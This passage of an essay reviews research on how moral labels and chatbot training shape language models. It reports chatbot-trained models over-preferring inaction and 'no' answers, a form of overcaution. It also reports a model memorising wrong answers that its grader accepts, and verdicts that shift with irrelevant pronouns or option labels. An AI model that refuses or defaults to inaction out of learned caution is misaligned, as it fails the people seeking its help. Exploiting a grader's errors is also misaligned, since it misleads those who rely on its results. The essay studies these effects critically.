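A judge's mistakes about single answers hardly spread to new questions. On the training questions, a judge accepted wrong answers from the model it had trained 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, because the model had memorised wrong answers that this judge would accept. On new questions, the difference was only 3 points. But preferences about form did spread. For example, in all eight runs, models trained with a grader that rewarded long answers also gave long answers to new questions.

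Yue and Vance explain that the grader is absent when the model answers a new question, so the model can use only what it can detect in the question or in its own answer. It can detect that a question is about a former state, but not that an annotator would have clicked the wrong button. This is a problem for moral labels because a prejudice is usually tied to something easy to detect, such as the word "Roma". If moral training works the same way, a dozen hostile labels about Roma campsites could affect a model's answers about Roma tenants, pupils and patients.

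That remains a conjecture. The experiments were about facts and used small models. The researchers also tried a task about refusing requests, but the judges' rejections did not cluster in particular categories, so the attempt was inconclusive.

Their remedy for factual questions is also hard to apply to moral ones. They asked the untrained model each question 32 times and, if at least 20 answers agreed, rewarded it for giving that answer. This worked about as well as an answer key, and the models kept roughly nine in ten of the former-state capitals. But if a model had already learned hostility to Roma people from its training text, its answers about them would probably agree too, and the method would reward those hostile answers.

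### Do chatbots exaggerate people's moral biases?

People tend to judge harm caused by acting more harshly than equal harm caused by doing nothing, which psychologists call omission bias. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared this bias in people and in four language models from 2024. In the first of its four studies, 285 Americans and the models considered 13 moral dilemmas, such as whether to report wrongdoing at work. The models favoured inaction more strongly than people did.

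404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of a job that you hate but that helps many people. In questions about helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99% of the time when it meant carrying on as before.

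The models were also biased towards answering "no", a bias that people hardly shared. In a study based on everyday dilemmas from Reddit, researchers asked both about doing something and about not doing it. Switching between the two wordings changed people's answers by 4.6 percentage points on average, and the models' answers by 9.8 to 33.7 points. The bias towards "no" is more clearly a mistake than the bias towards inaction. Many philosophers think that killing is worse than letting die, so some preference for inaction may be correct, but nobody thinks that the right thing to do depends on whether a question contains the word "not".

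The fourth study compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to find the source of the biases (Dolan, 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*). One had learned only to predict text, one had further training as a chatbot, and one, called Centaur, had further training on people's answers in psychology experiments. Only the chatbot version had strong biases towards inaction and answering "no". Cheung and colleagues conclude that the biases probably come from training for chatbot use, which reflects what the company and its users consider good behaviour.

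This is consistent with the models' different training goals. Centaur learned to predict human answers and did not exaggerate the biases, whereas the chatbot learned to give replies that people rate highly. Perhaps raters slightly prefer cautious advice, and training amplified that preference. But the comparison covers only one family of models, and chatbot training also uses data other than ratings, such as examples of harmful requests that the model should refuse. A cleaner test would train copies of one model on the same dilemmas, with labels from groups known to differ in omission bias, and compare the copies on new dilemmas.

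A follow-up study, *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026), tested 13 models on 218 dilemmas, each in two versions. In one dilemma, you have hit a deer with your car and it is suffering badly. In the first version, a friend will kill it painlessly if you say so. In the second, the friend is about to kill it unless you step in. A model that answers "no" both times leaves the deer to suffer in the first version and lets it die in the second.

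The share of double "no" answers ranged from 6% for GPT-4o to 55% for one of the smallest models, with newer models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 (18%) and Grok 4.3 (12%) in between. In each of three model families, the larger model gave fewer of them. These figures are hard to interpret because "no" always meant doing nothing, so a model with a habit of saying "no" would appear to prefer inaction. A double "no" can also reflect a consistent view, for instance that you should leave the decision to your friend.

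Lee and colleagues asked eight of the models to state a moral principle before answering. On average, this reduced double "no" answers from 30% to 21% but raised double "yes" answers from 6% to 11%. They changed only the prompts, so their results don't show how training affects the bias.

A model need not prefer inaction. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports how two models answered 1,000 requests for advice on each of two cases much like Schwitzgebel and Cushman's runaway boxcar. GPT-4o advised diverting the vehicle 42% of the time, and o1-mini, a model trained to reason at length before answering, did so 99% of the time. GPT-4o advised pushing a man into the vehicle's path 0% of the time, and o1-mini 40%. The same company released both models within months of each other, and the difference in their advice is not evidence of which was right.

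### Verdicts without reasons

A label records that an act is wrong but not why. Suppose every label in a small dataset is correct, and the acts labeled wrong are exactly those that upset someone. A model could match every label by calling an act wrong whenever it upsets someone. It would then label it wrong for a doctor to give a frightened child an injection, and acceptable to read a partner's messages as long as the partner never finds out. A larger dataset would probably include cases that contradict this rule, but other wrong rules might still fit.

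Models respond to features that have no moral importance. *Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs* (2026) reports that changing only the gender or pronoun in a sentence altered fairness judgments in six model families. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers to dilemmas changed when the options were labeled "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". Neither result shows that the models learned these responses from moral labels, since they could have learned them from ordinary text. But training on a dataset of verdicts wouldn't necessarily correct them.

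In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) argue that predicting people's moral verdicts is not moral competence. They compare a model that does this to a system that perfectly predicts how people answer mathematics questions. That system would reproduce common errors, such as the belief that dividing a number always makes it smaller, and wouldn't need to understand any mathematics.

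The researchers also tested other parts of moral competence, including whether models notice which facts matter. In their first experiment, 590 people compared six models' answers to 12 short published dilemmas with answers from non-experts. The models did as well as the non-experts or better on every measure, even though the researchers had picked the best human answer to each dilemma. But published dilemmas contain little besides the relevant facts, so for a second experiment the researchers wrote new ones that mixed these facts with irrelevant details. Several models then did significantly worse than people at identifying the relevant facts. The models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may do better. The first experiment also still relied on crowd judgment, because members of the public judged which answers were best.

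Tests of this kind are rare. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, reviews 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate language models' moral competence. All but one test the verdicts that models reach, and 52 compare those verdicts with a reference answer, often from crowdworkers. Although 33 papers ask models for reasons, none investigates whether those reasons determined the verdict. They would therefore not detect a model that called an act wrong because of a pronoun and then justified the verdict with a good paragraph about consent.

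The reviewers doubt that most hard moral questions have a reference answer. They would rather ask whether a model avoids clearly unreasonable verdicts, gives adequate reasons, treats similar cases alike and makes understandable mistakes. They also suggest training models on collected examples of good moral reasoning. These would give a model more information than verdicts alone, but someone still has to decide which reasoning is good. If raters overrate reasoning that is long or sounds scholarly, Yue and Vance's results suggest that the model would carry this preference over to new questions.

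A defender of prediction can reply that a system needn't be competent to provide evidence. A barometer reading is evidence about the chance of rain, even though the barometer doesn't understand weather. Similarly, in the arithmetic example, a system that predicts people's most common answer to 7 × 8 will output 56, because most adults know it. If a majority of annotators is nearly always right about everyday cruelty, and a model matches the majority on 95% of new cases, the model is right in about 95% of them. A developer could use it to flag chatbot replies that most people would find cruel.

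This reply is sound for cases like those in the training data, but only if people's verdicts are good evidence and the model generalizes from them using the right feature. A developer can test whether the model uses the right feature without settling any moral question, by changing names, pronouns and other irrelevant details and seeing whether the prediction changes. Using the predictor to flag a few bad replies is safer than training a chatbot to score well on it, since training would favour any replies that the predictor scores too highly.

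### When a model's advice changes the next vote

People who label training examples may have already asked chatbots for moral advice. Suppose a chatbot trained on verdicts from Marta's town tells Luka, the one dissenter, that it is acceptable for a campsite owner to turn a Roma family away, and Luka gives in. The next set of labels will be unanimous instead of nine to one, even though nobody has learned anything new about Roma families.

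*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) models this kind of loop mathematically. In the model, people try to estimate an unknown quantity and receive new, unbiased evidence in every round, so each of them would eventually find the true value on their own. But they also consult an AI system that bases its estimate on theirs. They treat the system's estimate as independent evidence, so they count their own opinions again.

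Let n be the number of people, a the weight the system gives to each person's opinion, and b the weight each person gives to the system's, where 1 means as much weight as their own. Each time an opinion passes from people to the system and back, its influence is multiplied by n × a × b. If this product is above 1, early errors grow faster than new evidence can correct them, and the group is certain to settle on a false belief. With 100 people, this happens when both weights are just above 0.1. If the product is at most 1, the group finds the truth. The result assumes that people never realise the system is repeating them, and it applies to moral questions only if those have correct answers and people keep receiving evidence about them.

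The researchers also ran a simulation in which 100 copies of a small language model played people with opinions on a topic, such as whether population decline is good for young people. In each round, the copies consulted an "authority" that summarised everybody's opinions. On all four topics, the group converged near one end of the range of opinion. The simulation illustrates the loop, but it gives little evidence of how strongly real people would respond, because the participants were language models following instructions about how far to trust the authority.

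For the third piece of evidence, Qiu and colleagues measured the variety of ideas about morality, politics and religion in users' messages, using about 840,000 real conversations with ChatGPT models over a year. By their main measure, the trend in variety turned downwards at each of three dates when a new model version replaced an old one. But over the whole period, variety fell among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5. When they followed individual heavy users, all six of their measures pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but only two of these results were statistically significant. They call the evidence early. Less variety in messages also needn't mean more agreement, since people can disagree sharply about a single topic.

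AI systems can correct people's mistakes as well as spread them. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites an experiment in which short conversations with an AI system reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, for at least two months. A chatbot could likewise tell Marta something true about Roma families that she would never hear from her neighbours, but it is less likely to do so if its developer trained it to agree with the neighbours.

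Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, use a simulation to ask whether frequent updating would prevent lock-in. It contains 1,000 people, each with a personal AI assistant. The values that best suit people's circumstances slowly change, and people learn about the change from experience. Meanwhile, each assistant pulls its user towards its own picture of that user's values, which may be out of date. In a simplified version, people end up behind by

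(1/w) × (1 + α/λ)

steps of change, where w is how fast people learn from experience, α how strongly the assistant pulls, and λ how fast it updates its picture.

With the simulation's usual value of w = 0.05, people whose assistants have no influence are 20 steps behind. With α and λ both at 0.1, they are 40 steps behind. If the assistant updates five times as fast (λ = 0.5), the lag shrinks to 24 steps. After a sudden large change, people with a weak assistant recovered quickly, while people with a strong one stayed stuck and kept using it because its answers still matched their own.

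These results support the main counterargument to worries about lock-in, that developers can train models to revise their views. Retraining a model on new labels takes much less time than Swiss men took to change their minds about women's suffrage. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that optimising a system towards any fixed statement of values, whether human ratings or written principles, is not a robust way to align it, but developers can change the target.

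Fast updating has limits that the simulation does not show. In the simulation, Tomašev and colleagues assume that some values suit people's circumstances best and that experience draws people towards them, and they say they are not making ethical claims. Real opinion can get worse for a while, as American opinion of homosexuality did before 1990, and an assistant that updated quickly would follow it. In Marta's town, such an assistant would track the neighbours' hostility and improve only after something else had changed their minds.

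New labels are also less informative if the annotators got their opinions from the previous model. A developer could check for this by comparing annotators who often ask chatbots for moral advice with those who rarely do. The two groups may differ in other ways, so a randomised experiment would be better. Qiu and colleagues suggest a browser extension that alters the chatbot replies people see. If people who saw different advice later gave different verdicts, the developer could estimate how much the old majority had influenced the new one through the model's advice.
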